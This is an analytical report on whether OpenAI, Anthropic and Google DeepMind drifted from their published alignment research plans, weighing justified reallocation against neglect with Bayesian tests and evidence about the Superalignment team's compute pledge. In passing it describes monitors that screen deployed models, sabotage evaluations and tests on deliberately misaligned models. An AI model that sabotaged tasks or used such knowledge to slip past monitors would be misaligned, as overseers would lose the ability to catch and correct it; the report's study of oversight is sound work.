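# Why AI labs moved away from their stated alignment research plans: justified updating or neglect

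## What the labs said they would work on

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Between 2022 and 2025, all three published accounts of the research they expected to need as their systems approached and then surpassed human ability. In this report, a *stated bet* is a line of alignment research that a lab publicly said it was relying on or would fund as a priority.

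Since then the labs have cut some of this work, renamed or moved other parts, and put more effort into testing and monitoring models already in use. *Drift* is a neutral word for any such departure from a lab's stated priorities. Some people who follow the labs see justified reallocation, in which the labs moved resources because evidence or circumstances had changed the value of each kind of safety work. Others see neglect, in which the labs put products, revenue or competition ahead of safety work that they had promised or that their systems needed. Both readings depend on what the labs had said, which differed in content and in how firmly they committed to it.

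### The research areas

In 2023 the usual way to align a language model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI paper, gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

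*Scalable oversight* tries to fix the ratings with methods that let people, usually with help from AI, supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Google DeepMind calls this area *amplified oversight*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the company's long account of its safety plans, uses the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but a second AI trained to find flaws can point to a few suspect lines, which a lawyer can judge quickly. In *debate*, the standard example of the approach, two copies of a model attack each other's answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a copy that hides a flaw will lose to the one that exposes it.

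In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a developer trains a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels, without trying to correct them, and hopes the model will outperform its supervisor. This might work because a model that can write complicated code probably already has some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor only has to draw that knowledge out. But the strong model could instead learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

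Burns and colleagues tested the idea with small models standing in for humans. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label fresh examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included, and trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers to see how well it could do at best. Their score, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), is the share of the distance between the small model and that best case which the method closes:

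PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (fully supervised strong model − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80% with full supervision, the gap between them is 20 points. A strong model that gets 75% when trained only on the weak supervisor's labels has recovered 15 of those points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with full supervision.

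A PGR of 0.75 can also reflect a gain of only one and a half points, if the supervisor scores 78%, the best case is 80% and the result is 79.5%. Computing a PGR requires correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human judgement, so researchers can measure it only on stand-ins for the real problem. Burns and colleagues found that their strong models typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks but did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They warned that the stand-in may be too easy, because today's models have already read a great deal of human-level work and superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out.

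*Automated alignment research* means using AI systems to propose, run and interpret alignment experiments. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a modest version, in which agents quickly tell safety researchers how a technique has changed a model's behaviour. In the most ambitious version, AI would do nearly all of the research and people would review it.

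*Evaluations* test what a model can do or tends to do, so that a developer can judge its risks. Google DeepMind builds some of them from real deployment situations in which a model could sabotage something, and checks whether it does. *Near-term safeguards* protect models in use now. For example, the same researchers helped develop probes for Gemini that use the model's internal activity to flag likely misuse.

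These areas overlap. Shah and colleagues want a lightweight monitor to screen a deployed model's actions and pass suspicious cases to a more resource-intensive one, which may itself use amplified oversight. Building the second monitor counts as both scalable oversight and a near-term safeguard, so any tally of who works on what depends partly on labelling.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the firmest of these plans on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They gave themselves four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had "secured to date".

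The goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align still more capable systems. The team planned to use scalable oversight and generalization to train the automated researcher on tasks that people find hard to judge. To check the result, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also test the whole procedure on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned, to see if its methods caught them. The July announcement does not use the term "weak-to-strong generalization". OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) introduced it five months later as a new research direction for the same problem.

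OpenAI had already proposed automating alignment research the year before. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu named three pillars of their work: human feedback, AI that helps people evaluate other AI, and AI that does alignment research. They admitted that nobody knew a method of alignment that would keep working at every level of capability, and that finding one was probably very hard. So they proposed to align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and have it continue the work. Such a system would need human-level skill only in the relevant fields, which they expected would make it easier to align than a general-purpose one. They also believed that checking research is much easier than producing it, so people could keep up as reviewers. But they acknowledged that a model good enough to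 speed up alignment research might be just as hard to align as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broadly human-level AI that the research was for, in which case it would be of little help.

OpenAI's new team kept the earlier alignment team's agenda. Most of the earlier team joined it, Leike said at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). In 2025, Shah and colleagues, at a competing lab, compared their approach with others and described OpenAI as focused on automating alignment research. They said they saw automation as a way to speed up the work, not as its primary aim.

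OpenAI's 2023 plan was to align an automated researcher first, using the training method and the checks, and then hand alignment research over to it. A later move towards automation is therefore not clearly a departure from the plan, but it could be one if OpenAI handed over the research before it had the training method and the checks.

OpenAI qualified its research plans but not its pledge of compute. It expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially", thought it would probably add entirely new areas, and admitted that success was not guaranteed. Replacing debate with a better method would therefore be consistent with the announcement, but giving the team much less compute would break the pledge. Safety work on ChatGPT would not count towards the pledge, because OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on current models.

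The pledge was smaller than it sounded. The 20% referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which the company meant to spend over four years. If that supply was 100 units, OpenAI had promised 20 units in total. If its supply later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 units would be only 2% of it. Leike insisted that 20% was "not a small amount", which may well have been true in 2023, but the announcement didn't explain how OpenAI would calculate the share or divide it between the years. People retelling the pledge soon left out the date. That same month, Liron Shapira wrote in an opinion piece for The Information that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of its compute resources to the team, a much larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

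In December 2023, OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants, called *Superalignment Fast Grants*, for work on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight and related topics.

### The looser plans of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Neither of the other labs promised anything so definite. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) listed six research directions: scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the algorithms that a neural network has learned), process-oriented learning (rewarding a model for sound steps instead of for results), the study of how models generalize from their training, tests for dangerous failures such as deception, and work on AI's effects on society. It is hard to tell how Anthropic ranked them. It called only interpretability "a big, risky bet", but it also thought that scalable oversight might be the most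 promising approach for systems beyond human level, and that process-oriented learning might be the most promising path up to that level and a little past it.

Anthropic gave no budget or deadline and called its plans "short-term bets that we are prepared to alter as we learn more". It reasoned that nobody knew how hard alignment would be. If it was easy, existing techniques would be nearly enough, and misuse and social disruption would deserve more attention. If it was close to impossible, the company's job would be to prove that and warn others. Anthropic expected its research to matter most if the difficulty was somewhere in between, and it expected to shift resources quickly as it learned which situation it was in.

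A plan like that is almost impossible to violate, but it does suggest that a change in the mix of research should reflect new information about how hard the problem is. By 2025 Anthropic was also giving a different kind of reason. Its Alignment Science Blog described an approach called Bumpers, which relies on repeated rounds of work on a model until the warning signs of misalignment stop appearing. The case for it rests on short timelines, the possibility that very capable AI is only a few years away, and it had already motivated "major parts" of the company's safety research. The 2023 text deals mostly with how hard AI is to align, which is a separate question from how soon it arrives.

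Google DeepMind's earlier document, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), largely describes past work. Published in August 2024, it names three "big bets" from the previous year and a half: amplified oversight, mechanistic interpretability and "frontier safety", which mostly meant evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and writing the company's rules for what to do about them. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far in 2024. The document says little about future work except that the team was revising its whole approach, since the three bets did not necessarily add up to a systematic way of dealing with the risk.

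The April 2025 revision contains the most specific choice between methods in any of the three labs' documents. Shah and colleagues planned to focus their oversight work "most heavily on debate". They preferred it to weak-to-strong generalization because they had more hope of improving the human's signal than of understanding and controlling how a model generalizes from a poor one. The experimental support for debate was thin. Eight months earlier, the team had reported that weak AI judges did no better with a debate than without one on tasks where the debaters had no private information. The debaters' arguments looked good to the researchers, so they blamed the judges and continued with debate, largely because of its theoretical properties. Because Google DeepMind chose debate after publishing these disappointing results, more results of the same kind would be a weaker reason than usual for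 dropping it.

The plan included no budget or date for results. Shah and colleagues called it a research agenda and asked readers to treat it as exploratory. They thought it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030, so they wanted an "anytime" approach, made up mainly of measures the company could quickly add to its existing way of building models. The team's later turn towards current Gemini models fits that preference better than it fits the emphasis on debate.

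Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had evaluations in their plans from the start. If evaluations have pushed alignment research aside at these labs, as some complain, that is a change in the proportions of the stated plan, and how large a change is acceptable is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's announcement made a sharper division between one team's work on superintelligence and the separate, existing work on the risks of current models.

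### Four things that get called drift

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate, readable features. Shah and Farquhar report that the team tried the tool on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. This is one of the clearest cases of a lab changing its plans, because the lab announced the change and gave its reason. It moved away from one method but continued its interpretability research.

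Underfunding is harder to see because the team may keep its name and continue to publish. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers published their weak-to-strong paper in December 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team later told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute, which readers could not have guessed from the paper.

Some of the planned work continues but is hard for outsiders to see. Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight" because "scalable" might suggest handling huge numbers of cases, as monitoring does, whereas its researchers mean supervising any single case well. Anyone who searches its output for the more common term will undercount the work. Unpublished research is a bigger problem. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of their oversight team's effort was going into experiments on debate, and that this work was still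 unpublished. An outsider counting papers could easily conclude that the lab had abandoned its main oversight plan of 2025, and so far the only evidence against that conclusion is the lab's own statement.

Sometimes another lab takes up a research plan. Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month to "continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). His new team's topics were scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, nearly the same as OpenAI's list from July 2023. Whether the field lost anything by the move depends on what Anthropic then did with those topics. Anthropic's experiments may have made some of OpenAI's less necessary, but they cannot count as OpenAI keeping its promise.

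## How to tell justified reallocation from neglect

Observers can describe almost any change in a lab's research as good judgement or as a broken promise, depending on whether they sympathise with the lab. Choosing between these explanations requires each to be specific enough that some possible fact would count against it.

A lab's move away from a research plan counts as justified reallocation only if the resources stayed in safety work and the people who moved them were acting on new evidence or changed circumstances. The decision can be justified even if the lab dropped a method on good evidence and learned years later that it would have worked.

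Neglect can explain a change of plan only if the lab withheld resources that it had promised or that the work needed, and did so at least partly for commercial reasons. It doesn't require anyone to intend harm. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model of how a race between firms could lead to neglect. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 for the independent evaluator METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition already leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If he is right, neglect is more likely at every lab, but competition alone can't explain why one lab kept a line of research that another dropped.

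*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), a guide to explaining single historical cases, recommends testing a hypothesis against specific alternatives rather than simply against its negation. It gives the example of a murder suspect whose glove turns up at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, "not neglect" covers good science, self-deception and the departure of a key manager. A fact that is likely under one of these may be unlikely under another, so how strongly it supports neglect depends on which alternative is being considered.

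### Explanations that fit neither

*Motivated updating* is a sincere change of view that someone reached too easily because it suited the lab's commercial interest. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio described a similar failing in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He recalled playing down colleagues' warnings for years because taking them seriously would have meant facing the harm his life's work could do. A manager who updates this way isn't lying and can often give reasons that predate the decision. The best sign of motivated updating is an uneven standard of proof, in which a lab ends research that earns nothing after one disappointing experiment but continues research that helps the product after several. Google DeepMind kept working on debate after poor results, which is mild evidence against motivated updating there, since debate had little immediate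 use in its products.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) tests whether a convenient belief is self-serving by checking whether people held it before they had the incentive and whether experts without the incentive share it. Alexander was defending AI company leaders against the charge that they warn of human extinction to boost their stock. The leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparably bad. Both checks also work for a change of research plan, but the survey is little help there. It found that 72% wanted AI safety research to have more priority, but that is about the total effort, not whether a lab should prefer monitoring to debate.

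*Loss of an internal sponsor* is a more mundane explanation. Research that brings in no revenue needs somebody senior to argue for its share of the chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said that Ilya Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough political capital to do that, and that he played no part in running the team after voting to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. If this is the main explanation, funding should fall soon after the sponsor goes, without any new research result or commercial pressure. A critic could reply that a company which funds safety only while one executive insists on it was neglecting safety all along. That may be a fair judgement of the company, but the two explanations still imply different timing, because a company that was neglecting the team from the beginning would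 probably have refused its requests while the sponsor was still there.

*Staff departures* can end a line of research even if the lab wants to continue it, because few people know how to do the work. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) listed several people who had left OpenAI, including Collin Burns, who led its weak-to-strong paper, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Schulman and Wu had written OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan with Jan Leike, who had already left. If departures are the cause, the work should stop after people leave, and the lab should try to replace them. If people leave because the lab has stopped supporting their work, the loss of support comes first and the departures are a result of neglect.

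Merging a safety team into other teams may change little except the organization chart. OpenAI folded the Superalignment team into its broader research efforts after the team's two leaders left, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). A merger can bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, but it can also leave long-term research without its own budget or anyone whose job is to defend it. A merger announcement is therefore weak evidence of either justified reallocation or neglect, and it is more useful to check whether the same people are publishing on the same topics a year later.

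Several of these explanations can be true of one lab because they apply to different people and different stages. Executives might refuse a team's requests for chips because they want the chips for a product launch. If the team's sponsor then loses influence and its best researchers quit, a new research head might merge the remaining staff into another group. By then a rival method may really look better, which would justify the merger even though the earlier refusals were neglect. It therefore makes more sense to judge each decision separately than to judge the company as a whole.

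A single decision can have mixed motives. Fairfield and Charman handle this by dividing two possible motives into five rival explanations: almost entirely the first, mostly the first, both about equally, mostly the second, and almost entirely the second. For a lab, "mostly reallocation, with some commercial pressure" would be a separate explanation. However, neighbouring explanations predict nearly the same things, so public evidence will seldom distinguish between them.

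### Six tests

The table gives the answer that each of the three main explanations would lead one to expect.

| Question | Justified reallocation | Neglect | Motivated updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reasons or negative results come before the move? | Yes | Usually not; reasons appear after criticism | Yes, but they are thin |
| Did the lab try the old bet at the promised scale? | Yes, or a smaller trial had already failed badly | No | Often not |
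| Did the freed resources stay within safety? | Yes | No, or only in part | Mostly, in work that also helps products |
| Did the supposed destination grow? | Yes | No, or only on paper | Yes |
| Did the lab say what would make it reverse? | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Do informed people without a commercial stake agree? | Mostly | Mostly not | They are divided or doubtful |

Dates are useful evidence because a company that cuts research to free up chips can find a scientific reason afterwards but cannot backdate a published negative result. The size of the result matters too, since most research programmes produce some disappointments. *Escalation of commitment* is the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action. *Project selection and termination*, a paper on how executives end projects, summarizes earlier research as suggesting that decision makers resist closing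 projects that perform badly. If AI labs are like other organizations in this way, a lab that drops a declared priority after one mild disappointment is behaving unusually, and something besides the result probably contributed. A lab that sticks to its plan doesn't automatically deserve credit either, because it may be clinging to an idea that has failed.

How strongly a negative result counts against a method depends on the scale of the trial. If the method needs large experiments and the lab funded only small ones, their failure is a poor reason to give up on it. A lab that is neglecting the work will tend not to fund the large ones. A lab can have legitimate reasons to stop early, such as a small pilot that fails in a way more computing power couldn't fix, but it should then be able to point to that pilot. This test is clearest for OpenAI's Superalignment team, the only one of the five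 cases in which a lab had promised a specific amount of computing power.

If a lab moved chips from alignment research to training a product, it did not reallocate them within safety, whatever its reasons were. But outsiders can seldom find out where the resources went. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was reassigning them within the company, which could have meant other safety work or ChatGPT. Some work is also hard to classify as safety or product work. A misuse filter, for example, protects the public and also makes the product easier to sell.

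Staff and chips can leave one safety team without reaching another, such as when people quit and the lab doesn't replace them, so it helps to check separately whether the effort went where the lab says it did. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a future approach that put much more weight on testing the models then in development. If this shift explains the end of Superalignment, OpenAI's testing teams should have gained people and influence over the next two years. Because the company was expanding fast, those teams would have grown somewhat anyway, so only growth beyond that would support the explanation.

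People who change their minds because of evidence can usually name evidence that would change them back. Heuer's method for comparing explanations, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), written for CIA analysts, ends with a list of future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong. A lab that publishes such a list gives outsiders a way to show that it was wrong, and a lab that moved for commercial reasons has more to lose by publishing one. Few organizations do this, so a missing list is only weak evidence of neglect. Anthropic came fairly close in 2023, when it said how its research mix would change with the difficulty of alignment, but it didn't say what measurement would determine how difficult alignment is.

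The best check on motivated updating is whether informed, disinterested people agree with the change, because a motivated manager can pass most of the other checks. Such people are scarce. Those who know most about a lab's unpublished results usually work there and own part of it, and researchers at rival labs have their own stakes. Safety nonprofits depend on donors who worry about AI, which gives them some incentive to find fault. Outsiders' views are more useful if they formed them before the lab changed course, since they can't have been taking sides over the change. The work they choose to do is also evidence. Leike's new team at Anthropic took up weak-to-strong generalization just after OpenAI had dissolved the team that introduced it, which suggests that some of the best-informed people did not think the idea was exhausted. But Leike had helped invent the research programme, so he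 was not a neutral judge of it.

### Weighing the evidence with likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two explanations. To estimate it, suppose that the first explanation is true and ask how surprising the evidence would be, then do the same for the second. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under reallocation ÷ probability of the evidence under neglect)

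The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real lab. Suppose a lab has ended a research programme, and an observer starts with even odds between justified reallocation and neglect. The observer then learns that the lab published a negative result about the programme before ending it. The probability of that might be 0.6 if the lab was reallocating for good reasons and 0.2 if it was neglecting the work. The publication is therefore three times as likely under justified reallocation (0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3), so the odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of reallocation.

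Next the observer learns that the lab had refused the programme its promised compute from the start. A lab that valued the work until the negative result came in would probably have supplied the compute before then, so the refusals might have a probability of 0.1 under reallocation and 0.6 under neglect. Multiplying the earlier odds of 3 to 1 for reallocation by 1/6 gives 1 to 2, so neglect is now twice as likely as reallocation. The negative result is still evidence for reallocation, but the refusals are stronger evidence for neglect.

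The words "from the start" matter a great deal. If the refusals began only after the negative result, they would be unsurprising under either explanation, with a probability of perhaps 0.5 under reallocation and 0.6 under neglect, and the odds would fall only from 3:1 to 2.5:1. Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing of the OpenAI team's trouble getting compute. Five agreed that it grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one insisted that it had existed from the beginning.

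An observer who compares only reallocation and neglect can easily end up confident in the wrong explanation, because motivated updating may be more likely than either. Suppose the observer initially considers all three equally likely, and gives the negative result a probability of 0.5 under motivated updating and the early refusals 0.3. Multiplying the two probabilities for each explanation gives 0.06 for reallocation, 0.12 for neglect and 0.15 for motivated updating, or about 18%, 36% and 45% of the total. Neglect is still twice as likely as reallocation, but motivated updating is now the most likely explanation.

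These figures involve a lot of guesswork, and Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that numbers in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. They think the main benefit of using numbers is that it shows where people disagree. Two observers who reach different verdicts on a lab may find that they agree about the negative result and disagree only about how often well-meaning companies break promises of compute. The arithmetic also guards against overconfidence. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive at about 1,000 to 1, and nothing in the example comes close to that.

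### Statements about timelines and repeated reports

Suppose the same lab now says it ended the programme because its timelines have shortened. A lab that really had changed its view would be likely to say this, perhaps with a probability of 0.8. But a lab that wanted the chips for a product might also say it, perhaps with a probability of 0.7, because the explanation is convenient and respectable. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8:7, which moves the odds of reallocation from 1:2 to 4:7, or from a 33% chance to 36%.

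Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has a similar example. Analysts judging whether Iraq will retaliate for an American bombing in 1993 give no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement on the matter, because he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack that never comes. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Fairfield and Charman argue more generally that the fact to weigh is that a certain source made a certain statement. Whether the statement is true is a separate question, and the answer depends on which explanation is correct.

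A lab's statement carries more weight if making it falsely would hurt the lab. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes several kinds of *costly signal*. Two of these are tying hands, where the speaker makes a public commitment and would suffer a loss for backing out, and sunk costs, where the speaker takes the loss at the outset. A forecast that powerful AI is close would be more convincing if the lab published it before the cuts than if it published it alongside them. A decision that sacrifices revenue and makes sense only if powerful AI is close would also be more convincing. Whether short timelines would justify the changes is a separate question, even if the lab sincerely believes in them.

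Another error is to count repeated reports as independent evidence. In May 2024 several outlets reported that OpenAI had not given the Superalignment team its promised compute. If each report favoured neglect by 6 to 1, multiplying the ratios for three of them would give 216 to 1. But the Quartz article repeated what Fortune's sources had told Kahn. Quartz could have run the same story whether those sources were right or wrong, so for anyone who has read Kahn's report, the Quartz article has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. The account carried by OODA Loop came from one person on the team, who may have been among Kahn's half-dozen sources. It deserves some additional weight, but much less than 6 to 1.

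Kahn's sources were not independent either. People familiar with the same small team would have heard many of the same complaints and may have shared a grievance. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating similar information from similar sources as a single piece of evidence. A record of OpenAI's chip allocations, or an account from an executive who turned down the requests, would add far more evidence than a seventh person from the team.

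### What resignations prove

People who leave a lab know things that outsiders don't. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He had been there four months and left two months before his shares in the company would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He also criticized his previous employer, OpenAI, in which he still owned shares. Giving up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic had done, especially since Coxon told Mills that he had *not* seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His testimony therefore slightly favours the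 company on whether it had already shortchanged its safety research, though many readers probably took his resignation as proof of neglect.

The most useful testimony is specific and comes from someone who was in a position to know. Leike said the team he led had struggled to get compute. Other staff could confirm or deny that, and OpenAI's records could settle it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had gradually lost trust in its leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. His judgement may have been sound, but an outsider can't check it against any of the six tests.

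The public also hears from a skewed sample. A researcher who thinks a change of plan was sensible has little reason to announce it, while one who resigns in protest may reach millions of readers. Most of the people reassigned from the Superalignment team never gave a public account under their own names, perhaps because they were content or perhaps because they wanted to keep their jobs. People who stay do occasionally speak up. After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that developers keep building partly because of commercial pressure. Both statements could embarrass their employer, which makes them more credible than a company spokesman's would be. But Hubinger was describing an unsolved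 problem, and Marks was describing why developers build AI at all. Neither said that Anthropic had taken resources away from safety.

Exit agreements distort the sample further. OpenAI's agreement barred departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. Heuer advises analysts to notice missing evidence, but missing complaints are informative only if people were free to complain. Before the terms became public in May 2024, former employees had a strong financial reason not to complain, whether or not OpenAI had neglected safety, so their silence is almost no evidence either way.

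Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. That month the company told former staff it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. A former employee's silence after that is somewhat better evidence that they had no serious complaint, although some will have stayed quiet to protect friendships, future jobs or the value of their shares.

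Resignations, like news reports, may not be independent of one another. Colleagues talk to each other and often leave together, so eight departures in one summer might share one cause or have separate ones. Departures may also become less informative about any single company. In October 2026 Bengio urged everyone who puts safety first to leave the frontier labs. If many follow that advice, some will leave labs that treat their safety teams well, and the people who remain to vouch for those labs will, on average, have been less worried to begin with.

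## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the promised fifth of its computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted a little over ten months. The company announced it on 5 July 2023 and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by that date. By 17 May 2024, both team leaders had resigned and OpenAI was moving the other members into different groups. It's hard to show that OpenAI broke this pledge, because the company never said how to measure the 20% and most of the people who have described how much compute the team received did so anonymously.

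### The promise and its sponsor

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #16*, Altman had been talking about endowing a prize, but over several meetings in spring 2023 he dropped the idea and argued for a team inside the company. Farrow and Marantz put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars. Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told them, "It was a pretty effective retention tool."

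Leike's remark suggests that OpenAI had a commercial reason to make the promise, whatever reasons it later had for breaking it. The company could reassure its safety researchers immediately by announcing the team, but would supply the chips over the next four years. Executives in that position are tempted to promise too much, even if they want the research to succeed.

The promise also depended on Sutskever's relationship with Altman, which was already failing. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board, and in May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board did so in November 2023 (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty*, 2026). The rift therefore began in late 2022 or earlier, well before the pledge. But Sutskever was secretive about it,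 and sent the board his evidence as disappearing messages because he feared Altman, so resentment of Sutskever probably can't explain any shortage of chips in the team's first four months.

According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), in mid-2023 OpenAI got the first results that made it confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These results gave OpenAI's research leaders an exciting new use for any spare chips, though they may have had nothing to do with the Superalignment team's troubles.

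### How OpenAI handed out chips

In a May 2024 report for Fortune, Kahn described two ways research groups at OpenAI could get graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Each group received a regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute to cover a new project.

Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the team's budget never came close to 20% and that its flex requests routinely failed. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, but others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. A member of the team similarly told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, which blocked the team's work. Mowshowitz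 quotes this account in *OpenAI: Exodus*.

OpenAI apparently had not set the 20% aside. If it had reserved a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023, the team could have used them without asking anyone. Instead, the team had to compete for compute each quarter with groups whose work fed into the next product, and the executives who chose between them were also responsible for those products. The team still published its weak-to-strong paper in December 2023, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had stymied its more ambitious ideas.

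### What the team received

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that the team actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, a figure missing from Kahn's report. One researcher said most of that was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

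All of this testimony comes from one side. Farrow and Marantz's four sources may overlap with Kahn's six, and the person who spoke to TechCrunch could belong to either group. Tech Brew later repeated the 1–2% figure, but it took the figure from the New Yorker and so adds no evidence. The account of Murati's reply may come from Leike alone, who had left for a competitor two years before he gave it. Mowshowitz, a critic of Altman, thought the New Yorker article mostly fair but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism.

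The claim that the team got far less than 20% is about as well supported as a claim from anonymous sources can be. The sources agree with one another, Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI could refute them all by publishing a few old budgets. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI disputes the reason given for the team's poor hardware but offers no other figure for its share of compute. The commercial motive is less certain because the researchers inferred it from how they were treated.

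### What the pledge required by May 2024

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

These readings differ enormously. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing in a year. From the announcement to 17 May 2024 was 317 days, or about 0.87 of a year. If compute accrued evenly within each year, OpenAI would have owed the following:

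| Reading of the pledge | Units owed by 17 May 2024 | Units owed by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 17.4 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 4.3 | 20 |
| 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1.7 | 20, with 14 in the last year |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.9 | 20, with 17 in the last year |

Under the most generous reading of the promise, the team could have used a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 machines for four years. Under the other readings, its total for the four years would have been a fifth of what those machines could do in one year.

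A team that received 1–2% of 100 units a year would have had between 0.9 and 1.7 units by the time it closed. That is 5–10% of what OpenAI should have provided by then on the first reading, and 20–40% on the second. On the back-loaded readings, OpenAI was roughly on schedule. Kahn's sources said only that the team never got anything close to 20%, which rules out the first reading but not the others.

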